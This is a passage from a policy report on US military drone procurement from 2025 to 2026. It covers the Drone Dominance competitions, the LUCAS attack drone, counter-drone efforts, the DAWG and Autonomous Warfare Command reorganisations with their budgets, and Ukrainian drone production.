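However, his timetable was much too pessimistic for products that already existed, even allowing for the flexible contracts he had recommended. His phrase "undoubtedly fail" also left out the actual result, in which part of what was promised arrived on time.

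Clark was right about his two main worries, industry's capacity and getting different companies' machines to work together. But the test failures in the final summer support Greenwalt's doubts about testing more than Clark's optimism, at least for the boats and the coordinating software.

Some systems turned out too expensive to buy in quantity, as Scharre had feared, but it is unclear whether added requirements were the reason. Hicks and Sherman say that preventing such additions took near-constant attention, which suggests that the danger was real and that they believe they contained it. The brigade listed many faults in the machines. Scharre would have accepted imperfect machines if the military replaced them within a few years, but it is too early to judge the replacements.

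Greenwalt had given Khanna a one-year test, and the first units finished training about two months before the year was up. Greenwalt had also wanted troops to be suggesting improvements within that year, and in about May 2025 Allen's office received the hour-long list he described.

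## Drone orders and deliveries after the deadline, July 2025 to December 2026

By late August 2026, a year after Replicator's deadline, companies had delivered 13,440 small attack drones under a newer programme, Drone Dominance. Measured by the number delivered, the United States had become much faster than it was under Replicator, which had probably delivered between several hundred and a little over a thousand systems in two years.

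Most of the difference comes from price. At the planned $5,000 each, 13,440 drones cost about $67 million. The same money would have bought about 450 drones at $150,000 each, Kumar's low-end figure for an American model. Some of the gain is real, because the companies delivered the cheap drones within six months of the first orders. Other programmes were not obviously quicker than Replicator. LUCAS, a long-range attack drone, took 18 months to go from proposal to a base in the Middle East. Replicator 2, the counter-drone effort, took more than 15 months to make its first purchase.

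| Programme | Target | Money | Ordered | Delivered | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | About 340,000 drones in two years; later, more than 200,000 by 2027 | $1.1 billion | 22,320 by August 2026; about 60,000 more planned | 13,440 by 25 August 2026 | 11 months from memo to first accepted drones |
| Army purchases | A million drones in two to three years | $518 million requested for fiscal 2027 | Unknown | Unknown | Aim set in November 2025 |
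| LUCAS | Unknown | $30 million for first production | Unknown | Dozens built by the first combat use | 18 months from proposal to deployment; 21 to combat |
| Replicator 2 | Better protection within 24 months of funding | Unknown | First purchase in January 2026 | Unknown | 15½ months from memo to first purchase |

### Drone Dominance

Hegseth signed his memo, "Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance", on 10 July 2025, seven weeks before Replicator's deadline. He complained that American units lacked the small, lethal drones they needed. Klare (2025) reports in *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* that Hegseth wanted the services to treat small drones as consumable supplies, more like ammunition than aircraft. He also promised to approve hundreds of American products for purchase and gave unit commanders more authority over small drones.

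In December 2025, *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025) described a plan to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 one-way attack drones over two years. The Pentagon would choose the suppliers in four competitions called Gauntlets. In the first, 12 companies would win orders for 30,000 drones at $5,000 each, and by the last, five companies would be making 150,000 at $2,300 each. Hegseth promised tens of thousands of drones in 2026 and "hundreds of thousands of them by 2027".

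The Drone Dominance Program's first selection took about 12 weeks, the same as for Replicator's first tranche, but this time the process included an open competition with flight tests. The programme published its request to industry on 17 December 2025, and military operators began flying the entries at Fort Benning, Georgia, two months later. On 5 March 2026 the programme's manager, Travis Metz, told senators that he would place orders "over the next few days", according to DroneXL (2026).

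The companies then fell behind. They were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. In June, when at least half were due, the programme's public leaderboard showed that they had shipped 2,960 of about 20,000, according to Breaking Defense. The military had formally accepted 1,040 of those. By 25 August, when every drone should have arrived, the count was 13,440 out of 22,320, or 60 percent. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) found from the same leaderboard that only three of the 11 companies had finished.

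Deliveries between those two counts averaged roughly 1,000 a week, compared with fewer than 18 a week for Replicator. At that rate, deliveries would have passed 20,000 in October, about enough to meet Hegseth's promise for 2026.

Officials were less exact about orders. Metz, by then DIU's deputy director, said of drones in a June release from the Department of War that "we have ordered 30,000", but his own programme's leaderboard showed 20,000. Outsiders could catch the discrepancy because Drone Dominance publishes each company's orders and deliveries. Replicator never published these figures, so a company could fall behind on its contract without the public knowing.

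The second round was larger and harder. In June, 49 companies brought 79 designs to a qualifying event in Michigan, according to a DIU release published by Alaska Native News (*Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, 2026). Nineteen companies went on to the main trials in Colorado. Harper reports that all 11 designs the operators tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent of the drones in the first round had reached 10. DIU then planned to buy about 60,000 drones. The largest known orders were 14,000 from Neros, a start-up founded by drone racers, and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (Terrill, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, 2026).

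Fifteen kilometres is about nine miles, so these drones are even less suited than the Switchblade to the distances of the Pacific.

It is doubtful that drone prices are falling as planned. DIU says the second round's drones are cheaper than the first's. But Neros has won orders worth about $100 million in the competitions for some 18,400 drones, including a bonus order of 2,000 for finishing its first batch. That averages roughly $5,400 each, although the total may include control stations and spare parts. The programme's overall target has also fallen from about 340,000 drones to "more than 200,000". The smaller target is consistent with Neros's average price, because $1.1 billion would pay about $3,200 each for 340,000 drones and $5,500 each for 200,000.

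The third round is due in spring 2027 and the last in the autumn. Even if the final winners take only five months to deliver, their drones will arrive in 2028, and most of the first winners failed to deliver in that time. The Pentagon could still order 200,000 drones by the end of 2027, but it is unlikely to have received them all by then.

### Who flies them and who aims them

Most of these are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using video from a camera on the front. They are much less autonomous than a reader might assume from their numbers.

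The better models can finish an attack by themselves. Neros says its Archer can fly itself "to an operator-selected target", which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. Skycutter's Shrike, the highest-scoring drone in the first round, avoids jamming by trailing up to 12.4 miles of cable. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* reports that the operator of another version of the Shrike can mark a target up to a kilometre away and leave the drone to steer into it. Because a person still chooses the target, the Pentagon's directive would class these drones as semi-autonomous, like the Switchblade.

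Perennial went further and advertised "precise, autonomous engagement" in the second round. The phrase leaves open who picked the targets.

The competition gives companies a reason to automate more. Owen West, the head of DIU, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in written testimony that each round would add more countermeasures against the drones. He expected companies to need features that reduced the mental load on the soldiers operating them. A drone that loses its link must complete the attack on its own or fail the test. The share of American drones that can finish an attack without a pilot will therefore probably rise with each round, even if nobody in the Pentagon intends to buy autonomous weapons.

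### Parts, inspections and pilots

Roblin infers that the most likely cause of the late deliveries is a shortage of parts made outside China. American law bars Chinese components from these drones, and there are too few alternative suppliers of motors, batteries, chips, sensors, speed controllers and navigation systems. Most of the companies had delivered only about half their orders, which fits his explanation because it suggests a shared problem more than unrelated factory failures.

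Inspection was a second bottleneck. By late August, no drones from three of the companies, including Skycutter, had passed it. Roblin could not tell whether inspectors had found faulty parts or the paperwork was slow. Checking a new drone against the Pentagon's "Blue List" means logging every component, and in a Department of War account, officials described that process as still a prototype. Inspection delays do not account for the nearly 9,000 drones that companies had not delivered at all.

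The shortage of parts was partly intentional. Officials knew that American suppliers could not meet the demand, and they placed large orders to persuade companies to build more factories. This is a reasonable way to create an industry, but it is hard to reconcile with a five-month delivery schedule. It also costs more. Metz told senators in March that he wanted to get the price below $2,000, while Ukraine was already using Chinese parts to make comparable drones for less than half that (The Washington Times (2026)).

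An attack drone also needs an explosive payload. The Pentagon published its list of preferred payload suppliers only in June 2026, as the first drones were arriving (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones*). The payloads were meant to fit any drone design. Until a unit has them, it can use its new drones for little besides practice.

The Army may have more trouble finding drone operators than drones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems Programs* (2026) cites a 2025 RAND study, which found that the Army could not train enough people to operate small drones. The Army also did not appear to have created a professional specialty for drone operators among its ground troops. In March 2026 it said it was rewriting its doctrine to account for drones.

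There is less public evidence about testing. Hegseth called for more of it in his memo (Everstine, *DOD Memo Calls For Fast UAS Procurement, Increased Testing*), and DIU runs Drone Dominance jointly with the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center, which should help with the shortage of ranges that the Harvard students found. Holding a large trial every six months is demanding, but the first two rounds took place roughly on time.

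### The Army's million drones

In November 2025 the Army set a goal of acquiring a million drones in two to three years, which would require between 6,400 and 9,600 a week. Drone Dominance, which supplies all the services, was receiving about 1,000 a week in the summer of 2026.

The Army's budget request also falls short of the aim. For fiscal 2027 it asked for about $350 million for its family of small drones and $169 million for a separate one-way attack drone. If it spent all of that on drones at $5,000 each, it could buy about 104,000. At Metz's goal of $2,000 each, it could buy 259,000, still fewer than the third of a million needed each year on the slower schedule. The Army could, however, get more money from Pentagon-wide funds.

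The Army also wants to build drones and parts itself, in government-owned depots, through a programme called SkyFoundry. It aims to make 10,000 drones within a year of receiving money. The $350 million the Army requested for 2027 includes $151 million for SkyFoundry, which leaves less for buying drones from companies.

Not all of the million drones would be weapons. The Army's small drones include the Black Hornet, a scout that weighs less than a third of a pound, and quadcopters that platoons use for reconnaissance. Soldiers direct both kinds.

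### Copying an Iranian drone

The Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS) is an American copy of Iran's Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone that Russia has launched at Ukraine by the thousand. The Arizona company SpektreWorks developed LUCAS from a practice target it had built to imitate the Shahed. According to *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026), the target carries 40 pounds about 500 miles, and LUCAS costs around $35,000. If LUCAS has the same range as the target, it could reach Taiwan from Okinawa, which none of the four aircraft the Pentagon named for Replicator could do.

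LUCAS took 18 months to go from proposal to deployment and 21 to reach combat. Michael Horowitz told Altman (2026), in *How America’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An “Indispensable” Weapon*, that the proposal reached him in May 2024. Hegseth inspected the drone in the Pentagon courtyard in July 2025, as the Deccan Herald recounts. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had the drones at a base there by 23 November 2025, and American forces fired them at Iran on 28 February 2026. Admirers of LUCAS cite a shorter time of seven or eight months because they count from its unveiling.

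That is still very fast for a new American weapon. Replicator made its first deliveries in only nine months, but those products already existed. LUCAS is better compared with Replicator's unfinished systems, some of which were still failing tests after two years.

The quantities were small. SpektreWorks received $30 million for its first production. The newsletter article *LUCAS* gives a price of $35,000 to $40,000 per drone, so the money would pay for about 750 to 860 drones if the company spent it on nothing else. Militarnyi's *US Plans to Mass-Produce LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Used in Strikes on Iran* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had built only dozens around the time of the first strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces had launched "countless" attack drones, which would be an exaggeration if the Journal was right.

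Money was not much of an obstacle for LUCAS, which did better than Replicator's troubled systems. Horowitz recalls needing tens of millions of dollars, a small sum for the Pentagon, though nobody had budgeted for it. He says nobody opposed the idea, and he and his colleagues eventually persuaded Hicks that it was worth the risk at that price. After the original supporters left government, a Pentagon research official named Alex Lovett kept the project going, and the Trump administration finished it. Horowitz promoted LUCAS himself, so he has reason to praise it, but he gives much of the credit to others, including his successors.

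The design mattered more. LUCAS copied a drone that had already flown in a long war, so the engineers knew the basic design would work. The Journal reported that LUCAS was only a mock-up when officials chose it over more mature rivals. That choice need not contradict the lesson that Replicator's planners should have avoided unfinished products, because Replicator's engineers had no working example of software that could coordinate hundreds of boats and aircraft from different companies.

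Central Command also had an urgent use for LUCAS, while Replicator's main customer, in the Pacific, was preparing for a war that might never happen. In September 2025 Central Command created a task force to speed new equipment to its troops, and in December it announced a LUCAS squadron, Task Force Scorpion Strike. A ship launched one of the drones in the Persian Gulf that month, about ten weeks before the war with Iran began.

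It is hard to judge how well LUCAS performed, partly because the Pentagon has not said which targets the drone hit in Iran. According to The Aviationist (2026), videos from March showed it striking an Iranian-backed militia in Iraq, where residents also captured one nearly intact. Cooper called the drone "indispensable", but Wayne Phelps, a retired Marine officer who has written a book on drone warfare, told Aerospace America that it was too early to tell from public reports how well it had worked. Horowitz thinks LUCAS is accurate but fairly easy to shoot down, so he would fire it in large numbers or use it to distract defenders from better missiles.

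He also estimated that the cost of 400 Tomahawk cruise missiles would buy 46,000 LUCAS drones, which implies a price of about $4 million per Tomahawk. At Phelps's figure of just over $2 million, the cost of 400 would buy about 23,000 drones. Neither estimate accounts for the Tomahawk's much larger warhead, and Horowitz agrees that LUCAS cannot replace the missile.

LUCAS flies itself for most of its journey, so it is more autonomous than a first-person-view drone. Some LUCAS drones carry a camera and a satellite link, which let people redirect them from hundreds of miles away. Lorin Selby, a retired admiral who advises an investment fund, told Aerospace America that the drones can also coordinate with one another "while keeping humans in the loop". The military plans to add swarming software called Hivemind, according to TWZ. Horowitz sees no reason in principle why LUCAS could not chase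 moving targets, and says its possible missions depend as much on software as on hardware. A drone bought to fly to a fixed point could therefore later search for its own targets, if the Pentagon allowed it.

By mid-March 2026 the Pentagon was planning to mass-produce the LUCAS attack drone (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War*, 2026). The government owns the design, so it can hire several manufacturers at once, as Horowitz recommends. In November the Pentagon gave the robotics company Machina $9 million to prove that its machines could build LUCAS at remote sites (Altman, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*, 2026). The Army's plan for using the drone against ships and missiles in the Pacific and Europe was still "taking shape" in October (Trevithick and Altman, *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones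 Against Its Adversaries*, 2026).

The Pentagon sent about 1,300 attack drones to the Middle East in 2026 but did not say how many were LUCAS. That total gives the best available upper limit on output. Even if all of them were LUCAS, the rate would be about 30 a week, faster than Replicator but a tiny fraction of the rate for the small drones.

### Defending against other people's drones

Austin announced Replicator 2 in a memo dated 27 September 2024. He wanted "meaningfully improved" protection against small drones for the military's most important sites within 24 months of Congress approving the money, which the Pentagon would request for fiscal 2026 (Albon (2024), in *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon’s Replicator buying push*). That fiscal year began in October 2025, so if the 24 months run from its appropriation, the deadline is October 2027 at the earliest. He also set no target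 number of systems, so officials will find it much easier to declare success than with Replicator 1.

In August 2025 Hegseth moved Replicator 2's resources into a new organisation, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work on stopping small drones. The Congressional Research Service dates the first Replicator 2 purchase to 11 January 2026. Hicks had approved Replicator 1's first systems in under four months, but she could choose from programmes that were already funded. Replicator 2 had to wait for its own funding and was moved to the task force in the meantime.

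Fortem's DroneHunter F700, reportedly chosen for Replicator, chases other drones and catches them in a net. Interceptors like this may need more autonomy than attack drones, because a person has little time to react when several small drones arrive together. The Pentagon's rules also make this autonomy easier to allow, because the exemption from senior review for supervised base defences would probably let the task force buy interceptors that pick their own targets.

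The task force bought much more after the war with Iran began. In May it gave Perennial a contract worth up to $500 million for interceptors and attack drones. By November the task force had delivered 24,000 counter-drone systems to the Middle East. These systems, along with the attack drones and uncrewed vessels sent there, cost about $782 million, according to the Pentagon release in Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The release does not specify how many of the 24,000 came from Replicator 2, or how many were interceptors rather than simpler equipment such as sensors and jammers.

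## Budgets, control software and a new command, 2025 to 2026

Hicks had planned to spend about $500 million a year on Replicator. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion in fiscal 2027 for the organisation that inherited Replicator, about 109 times as much. By early December 2026, nearly all of that money depended on a bill that Congress was unlikely to pass.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) took over Replicator's first line of effort from DIU in the second half of 2025. The Pentagon placed it under Special Operations Command, which directs troops and buys some of their equipment. According to MeriTalk, DAWG was to be a "pathfinder" for bringing troops AI, uncrewed systems and the software that directs them. It started with a budget of $225.9 million, less than half of what Hicks had planned for a year of Replicator.

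### Requested, appropriated and spent

In addition to DAWG's own budget, the reconciliation law of July 2025 provided money for expanding the kinds of capability Replicator 1 had bought. It included a $500 million line for attritable systems, and Hicks and Sherman estimate the total at $4 billion to $8 billion. The range is wide, presumably because it is hard to tell which lines should count. Even the low figure is four times Replicator's planned two-year budget.

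An appropriation permits the Pentagon to spend money. The department must then obligate the money, usually by signing a contract, and it pays the company later. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators complained that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the reconciliation law's money almost a year after Congress passed it. If the department obligated the drone money at the same rate, it had obligated $2 billion to $4 billion of Hicks and Sherman's total by the summer of 2026, and had paid out less. This is a rough guess, because the law also funded large projects such as missile defense, and the department may have obligated that money at a different rate.

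| Money | Amount | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attritable systems line, July 2025 law | $500 million | Appropriated |
| All Replicator-like lines in that law | $4 billion to $8 billion (Hicks and Sherman's estimate) | Appropriated; perhaps half obligated |
| DAWG's budget before the 2027 request | $225.9 million | Earlier funding |
| DAWG, fiscal 2027 request | $54.6 billion | Requested |
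| DAWG, House committee bill | $1 billion | Proposed |
| DAWG, Senate committee bill | $3 billion "additional" | Proposed |
| Hegseth's call in October 2026 | About $50 billion | Requested; probably overlaps with the DAWG request |

The $54.6 billion figure comes from The Cipher Brief, which notes that it exceeded the $52.8 billion request for the whole Marine Corps. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) instead lists $53.6 billion for a "Drone Dominance initiative", which is far broader than the $1.1 billion programme of the same name. The two totals differ by $1 billion, the amount that House appropriators later gave DAWG in their regular bill. The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon asked for $1 billion through ordinary appropriations and $53.6 billion through reconciliation. Reconciliation would then account for about 98 percent of the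 request, which fits the assessment by Inside Government Contracts (2026) that nearly all of DAWG's new money depended on a reconciliation bill.

Buying uncrewed systems accounted for $16.9 billion of the $53.6 billion, less than a third. Another $14.4 billion was for defenses against such systems, and $13.5 billion was for keeping forces supplied under attack. The planners also wanted $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, more than a quarter of what they would spend on buying the machines. With this budget, they would not have repeated Replicator's early neglect of software. The remaining $4.3 billion was for personnel and institutional systems.

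Congressional committees supported a much smaller effort. In June, the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) included $1 billion for DAWG, under 2 percent of the request, and $1.4 billion for the counter-drone task force, JIATF 401. The administration was counting on a separate $350 billion reconciliation package to fund much of its defense budget, according to MeriTalk.

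Senate appropriators released their bill on 16 November. It gives DAWG an additional $3 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, which misnames the group the "Defense Autonomous Working Group". It is unclear whether this is on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary request. If so, the total would be $4 billion, about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted but eight times Replicator's planned annual budget.

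The senators also spread the money across the military services, in keeping with their committee's long-standing dislike of central offices. This would leave much of the money in the services' accounts while Hegseth was trying to centralise the work.

The two sides also disagreed about how to fund drones. Hegseth described the $50 billion he called for on 14 October as a one-time investment to get production going. Mitch McConnell, who chaired the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said in a Senate Appropriations Committee release (2026) that deterrence was a bigger project than "one-time surges of cash". A single large payment can fund factories and a first stockpile. But units use up attritable drones, and the designs date quickly, so the factories need more orders the following year. McConnell has the better argument unless the Pentagon puts those later orders into its regular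 budget.

Hegseth's $50 billion was probably mostly the same money as the reconciliation part of the 2027 request. Oliverio treats it as separate but concedes that the budget documents do not make this clear. Adding the two would give more than $100 billion but probably count most of the $50 billion twice. Hegseth predicted "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack drones that year and millions in later years. Drone Dominance's known orders and plans at the time totaled roughly 82,000.

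The prospects for reconciliation had been poor for months. In June, Senate appropriators already doubted that another defense bill of this kind would pass (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill*). The November elections made passage even less likely. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, wrote that the bill was probably off the table and that the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about capping defense spending at $1 trillion. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on McConnell's subcommittee, thought Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart, 23 November 2026, *Coons*). He also expected the final defense total to be closer to $1 trillion than the roughly $1.07 trillion in the committees' bills, so even the smaller sums for drones in those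 bills might shrink.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was operating under another continuing resolution. Such laws do not extend reconciliation funding, but the department can keep using what it has left. In DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), an official working on Golden Dome, the planned national missile defense, said her programme was progressing on reconciliation money it had already obligated. Drone programmes with contracts in place could do the same for a while, but new ones would have to wait.

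The $782 million for 2026 deliveries to the Middle East is one of the few public figures for spending on delivered equipment. It excludes every other region, but it gives a sense of how far deliveries were from the request.

### Turning one order into many tasks

DAWG wanted to add a layer, called an orchestrator, above Replicator's coordinating software. The orchestrator would let one commander direct a mixed group of machines without planning each one's movements.

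A commander might say, "Watch this strait until dawn, stay five miles from the coast, and report any ship heading east." The orchestrator has to turn this into a structured order with an area, a time limit, a restriction and a type of event to report. It then breaks the order into jobs, such as covering the northern half of the strait or relaying signals, and assigns each job to a machine with a suitable sensor and enough fuel. The control software on each machine does the steering. When a drone fails or finds something, the orchestrator changes the plan.

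A language model is useful mainly for understanding the order, since ordinary planning algorithms can do much of the assigning. The model's interpretation of the order is harder to check than the assignments. If the software mistakes "stay five miles from the coast" for "stay within five miles of the coast", it sends the whole group to the wrong place, whereas a pilot who mishears the order misdirects one drone. Designers can reduce the danger by showing the commander the plan on a map before the drones move, though that takes time and only helps if the commander looks carefully.

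In January 2026 DAWG and DIU announced a contest for orchestrator software with up to $100 million in prizes. The software was meant to let commanders state in plain language the effect they wanted, its limits and its timing. Some of the companies that build the most capable AI models sought to take part. Bloomberg reported in February that SpaceX and xAI, the AI developer it had just acquired, were competing. It also reported that OpenAI's technology was part of a bid led by Applied Intuition, a maker of software for autonomous vehicles. OpenAI's technology would turn spoken orders into digital instructions but would not fly the drones or choose targets. Anthropic also submitted a proposal, according to Bloomberg, but the Pentagon did not select it.

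The limit on OpenAI's role matters because a translator has no direct control over a weapon. But translation and targeting are not always easy to separate. If a commander orders drones to attack "the launchers behind the ridge", a person or a piece of software has to decide which vehicles that phrase covers. If software decides and the drones attack whatever fits, the system as a whole has selected the targets, even if each company's part looks harmless. Bondar and Mande's CSIS paper treats the whole chain of software, from combining sensor reports to deciding when to strike, as a weapon system in its own right.

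A second project, Swarm Forge, came out of the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”* describes it as a competition that pairs combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) required such projects to show their progress to the deputy secretary every month and to hold a first demonstration with users within six months, by July.

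In October a new unit called Task Force Easy was leading part of this work. Its commander, Colonel Michael Penn, told an Army conference that American forces were "slower, less effective" at adapting new technology than their adversaries. *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy* (Vincent, 2026) reports that his team was initially concentrating on first-person-view attack drones, which troops normally fly one at a time. Penn's account suggests that the military was still improving individual drones and their operators, while the software for directing hundreds together remained in development. Penn considered it more important to be able to keep updating equipment than to place any one large order.

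### One manager for most uncrewed systems

In June 2025 Hegseth told senators about Replicator's "enormous strides". On 29 June 2026 he signed a memo that gave a single official control over most of the Pentagon's uncrewed systems. In it he wrote that "the United States has been slow to field these capabilities at scale", while adversaries together built millions of uncrewed systems a year.

The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives one manager a portfolio of uncrewed aircraft up to about 1,320 pounds, all ground robots, most uncrewed vessels, swarming software and counter-drone systems. It excludes the most expensive programmes, such as the Air Force's drones that fly alongside fighter jets, and also the Navy's existing medium-sized uncrewed ship. The manager reports to the deputy secretary of defense, and only the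 deputy and Hegseth have more authority over buying the systems in the portfolio. DAWG came under the manager's direction on the day of the memo, but its staff stayed where they were in the organisation.

Most of the manager's powers correspond to something that had slowed Replicator.

| New power | Delay that Replicator met | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct the services' drone budgets and seek reprogramming | Hicks's team had to find money in budgets already written | Quicker agreement inside the Pentagon; Congress must still approve larger moves |
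| Choose contracting offices and make them put drones first | DIU had too few skilled negotiators and its average contract took over six months | Drones move up the queue; negotiators remain scarce |
| Set standards for software and connections | Companies' machines could not work together | Large, if the manager refuses to buy products that don't comply |
| Oversee testing and decide when a system is ready for mass production | Suitable ranges were scarce, and civilian rules limited flights and jamming | Small for the civilian rules, which other agencies control |
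| Oversee supply, maintenance and preparations for use | The services began planning late | Large, if the manager brings them in early |
| Decide what to classify | DIU lacked the authority, and the guide took until spring 2024 | Removes the gap in authority |
| Nominate programmes for top production priority | Some factories built drones slowly | Better access to scarce parts, but no new suppliers |

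Hicks had to persuade the services and rely on her rank when they resisted. The new manager can direct changes to the services' drone budgets, and the deputy secretary settles disputes. This should save time if the deputy usually sides with the manager.

The memo also created an executive board, chaired by the deputy secretary, with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, two under secretaries and the heads of the services. The manager must report progress monthly and appear in person quarterly. The board largely recreates the steering group that Hicks and Grady had run.

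Putting so many decisions in one office creates a conflict of interest. The manager must get drones to troops quickly, but also sets their safety standards, oversees their operational tests and decides when they are ready for mass production. Hegseth wrote that "speed of execution is paramount". The manager can stop a system from reaching the troops, but doing so would mean missing the manager's own targets. The policy office keeps the lead on rules for autonomous weapons, though it must now coordinate all policy on uncrewed systems with the manager. That presumably includes the directive rewrite that Trump had ordered earlier that month.

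Hegseth did not name a manager in the memo or say when he would appoint one, as Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* pointed out. Every deadline ran from the appointment, after which the manager had 90 days to list the portfolio's programmes and submit an implementation plan, and 120 days to plan the main changes. It was also unclear what would happen to the services' existing drone offices. By October the new office was operating, and DAWG had become Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare, which reported to it.

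### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced an even larger reorganisation on 30 September 2026, three months after the memo. The Autonomous Warfare Command would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The services normally recruit, train and equip forces, while combatant commands use them in operations. Special Operations Command does some of both, and Hegseth wanted the new command to both buy and use drones. Engineers and troops could then change a design together without passing a request through several offices.

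In April 2026 the Pentagon was planning a lower-level command within an existing combatant command. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, set up its own body with almost the same name that month (*Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed allowing, but not requiring, the Pentagon to create a full combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems (*Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

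Hegseth assigned the preparations to a team called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army. Owen West took leave from running DIU to lead the team, with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who had developed uncrewed systems for special forces, as his deputy.

On 30 November the two men sent senior officials a one-page schedule, which Vincent obtained and described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They planned to tell the services by 4 December to create careers in robotics, to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of the month, and to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach initial operational capability, when it can begin some of its work, by 1 October 2027. That is 25 months after Replicator's deadline, a gap slightly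 longer than the time Hicks had allowed for the whole of Replicator. Purchases could continue in the meantime, but the people running them would have to adapt to another reorganisation.

The new headquarters may be hard to staff because it needs experienced drone operators and engineers, and the Army was already short of operators for its own units. The Army has a robotics specialty for warrant officers, and Hegseth promised similar career paths in every service. These would help over several years, but probably not by October 2027. Two days after Hegseth's speech, the Army also created its own autonomy command (Demarest, 2026, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*), which could either train people for the new headquarters or compete with it for staff.

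Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute objected to the new command's design in an article carried by Common Dreams. Most combatant commands cover a region or a function, but this one would cover a class of tools. Carr expects many robots to become part of a soldier's personal equipment, and wants the services to control them at the lowest level. He is probably right about small scouts and first-person-view drones, which an infantry platoon needs on hand. Specialists are better suited to running a fleet of uncrewed boats or software that directs a thousand aircraft. Hegseth said he would move money and decisions closer to front-line units, and if the command did so, it would answer part of Carr's objection.

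The command's start-up money was supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, but Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reported in October that the bill's passage was in doubt. A new combatant command also needs authorisation from Congress. Anticipating a refusal, West and Strasiser wrote that the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegation would let Hegseth begin much of the work without a new law, but he would have to fund the command with money that Congress had already provided for other purposes.

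## How fast Ukraine, Russia and China built drones in the same years

Ukrainian companies built at least 1.7 million drones in 2024, the year of Replicator's first deliveries. Russia went from assembling Iranian attack drones from kits in 2023 to making several thousand long-range attack drones a month in 2026. Replicator probably delivered between several hundred and a little over a thousand systems in two years, so it is a poor guide to how fast militaries can equip themselves with drones. Its pace fits a country at peace, but it is harder to tell whether it also reflects something specific to the United States, because Ukraine and Russia were both fighting a major war.

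### Ukraine from 2022 to 2026

The most consistent early figures come from Ukraine's now-abolished Ministry of Strategic Industries. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian companies produce 1.7 mln drones in 2024 against 1,200 in 2022* (2025) gives the ministry's count of drones approved for military use. The ministry had a reason to advertise growth because it was reporting on its own pilot scheme for buying drones. Its count also leaves out drones that charities, city councils and army units ordered for themselves, so it starts too low, since volunteers paid for much of the supply early in the war.

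Other estimates are higher. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that seven companies built about 5,000 drones in 2022. The Georgetown Security Studies Review gives 600,000 for 2023 and 2.2 million for 2024. OSW's *Game of drones* (2025), from a think tank funded by the Polish government, gives the same figure for 2024 and a forecast of more than 4.5 million for 2025.

Deliveries are a firmer measure than factory capacity, which the ministry put at 8 million drones for 2025. The defense minister said the armed forces were to receive 3 million first-person-view (FPV) drones that year, almost two and a half times as many as in 2024 (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*).

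The figures for 2026 are mostly plans. In January, Ukraine planned to build 7 million drones that year (Euromaidan Press, 2026, *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*). By June, President Volodymyr Zelensky expected about 10 million by the end of the year (Костенко, 2026, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*). A month later, he said Ukraine already made 10 million a year and was aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Ukraine wants foreign governments to pay for its spare capacity, which gives officials a reason to quote large numbers.

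| Year | Ministry's count of approved drones | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,200 | About 5,000 built |
| 2023 | 415,030 | 600,000 built |
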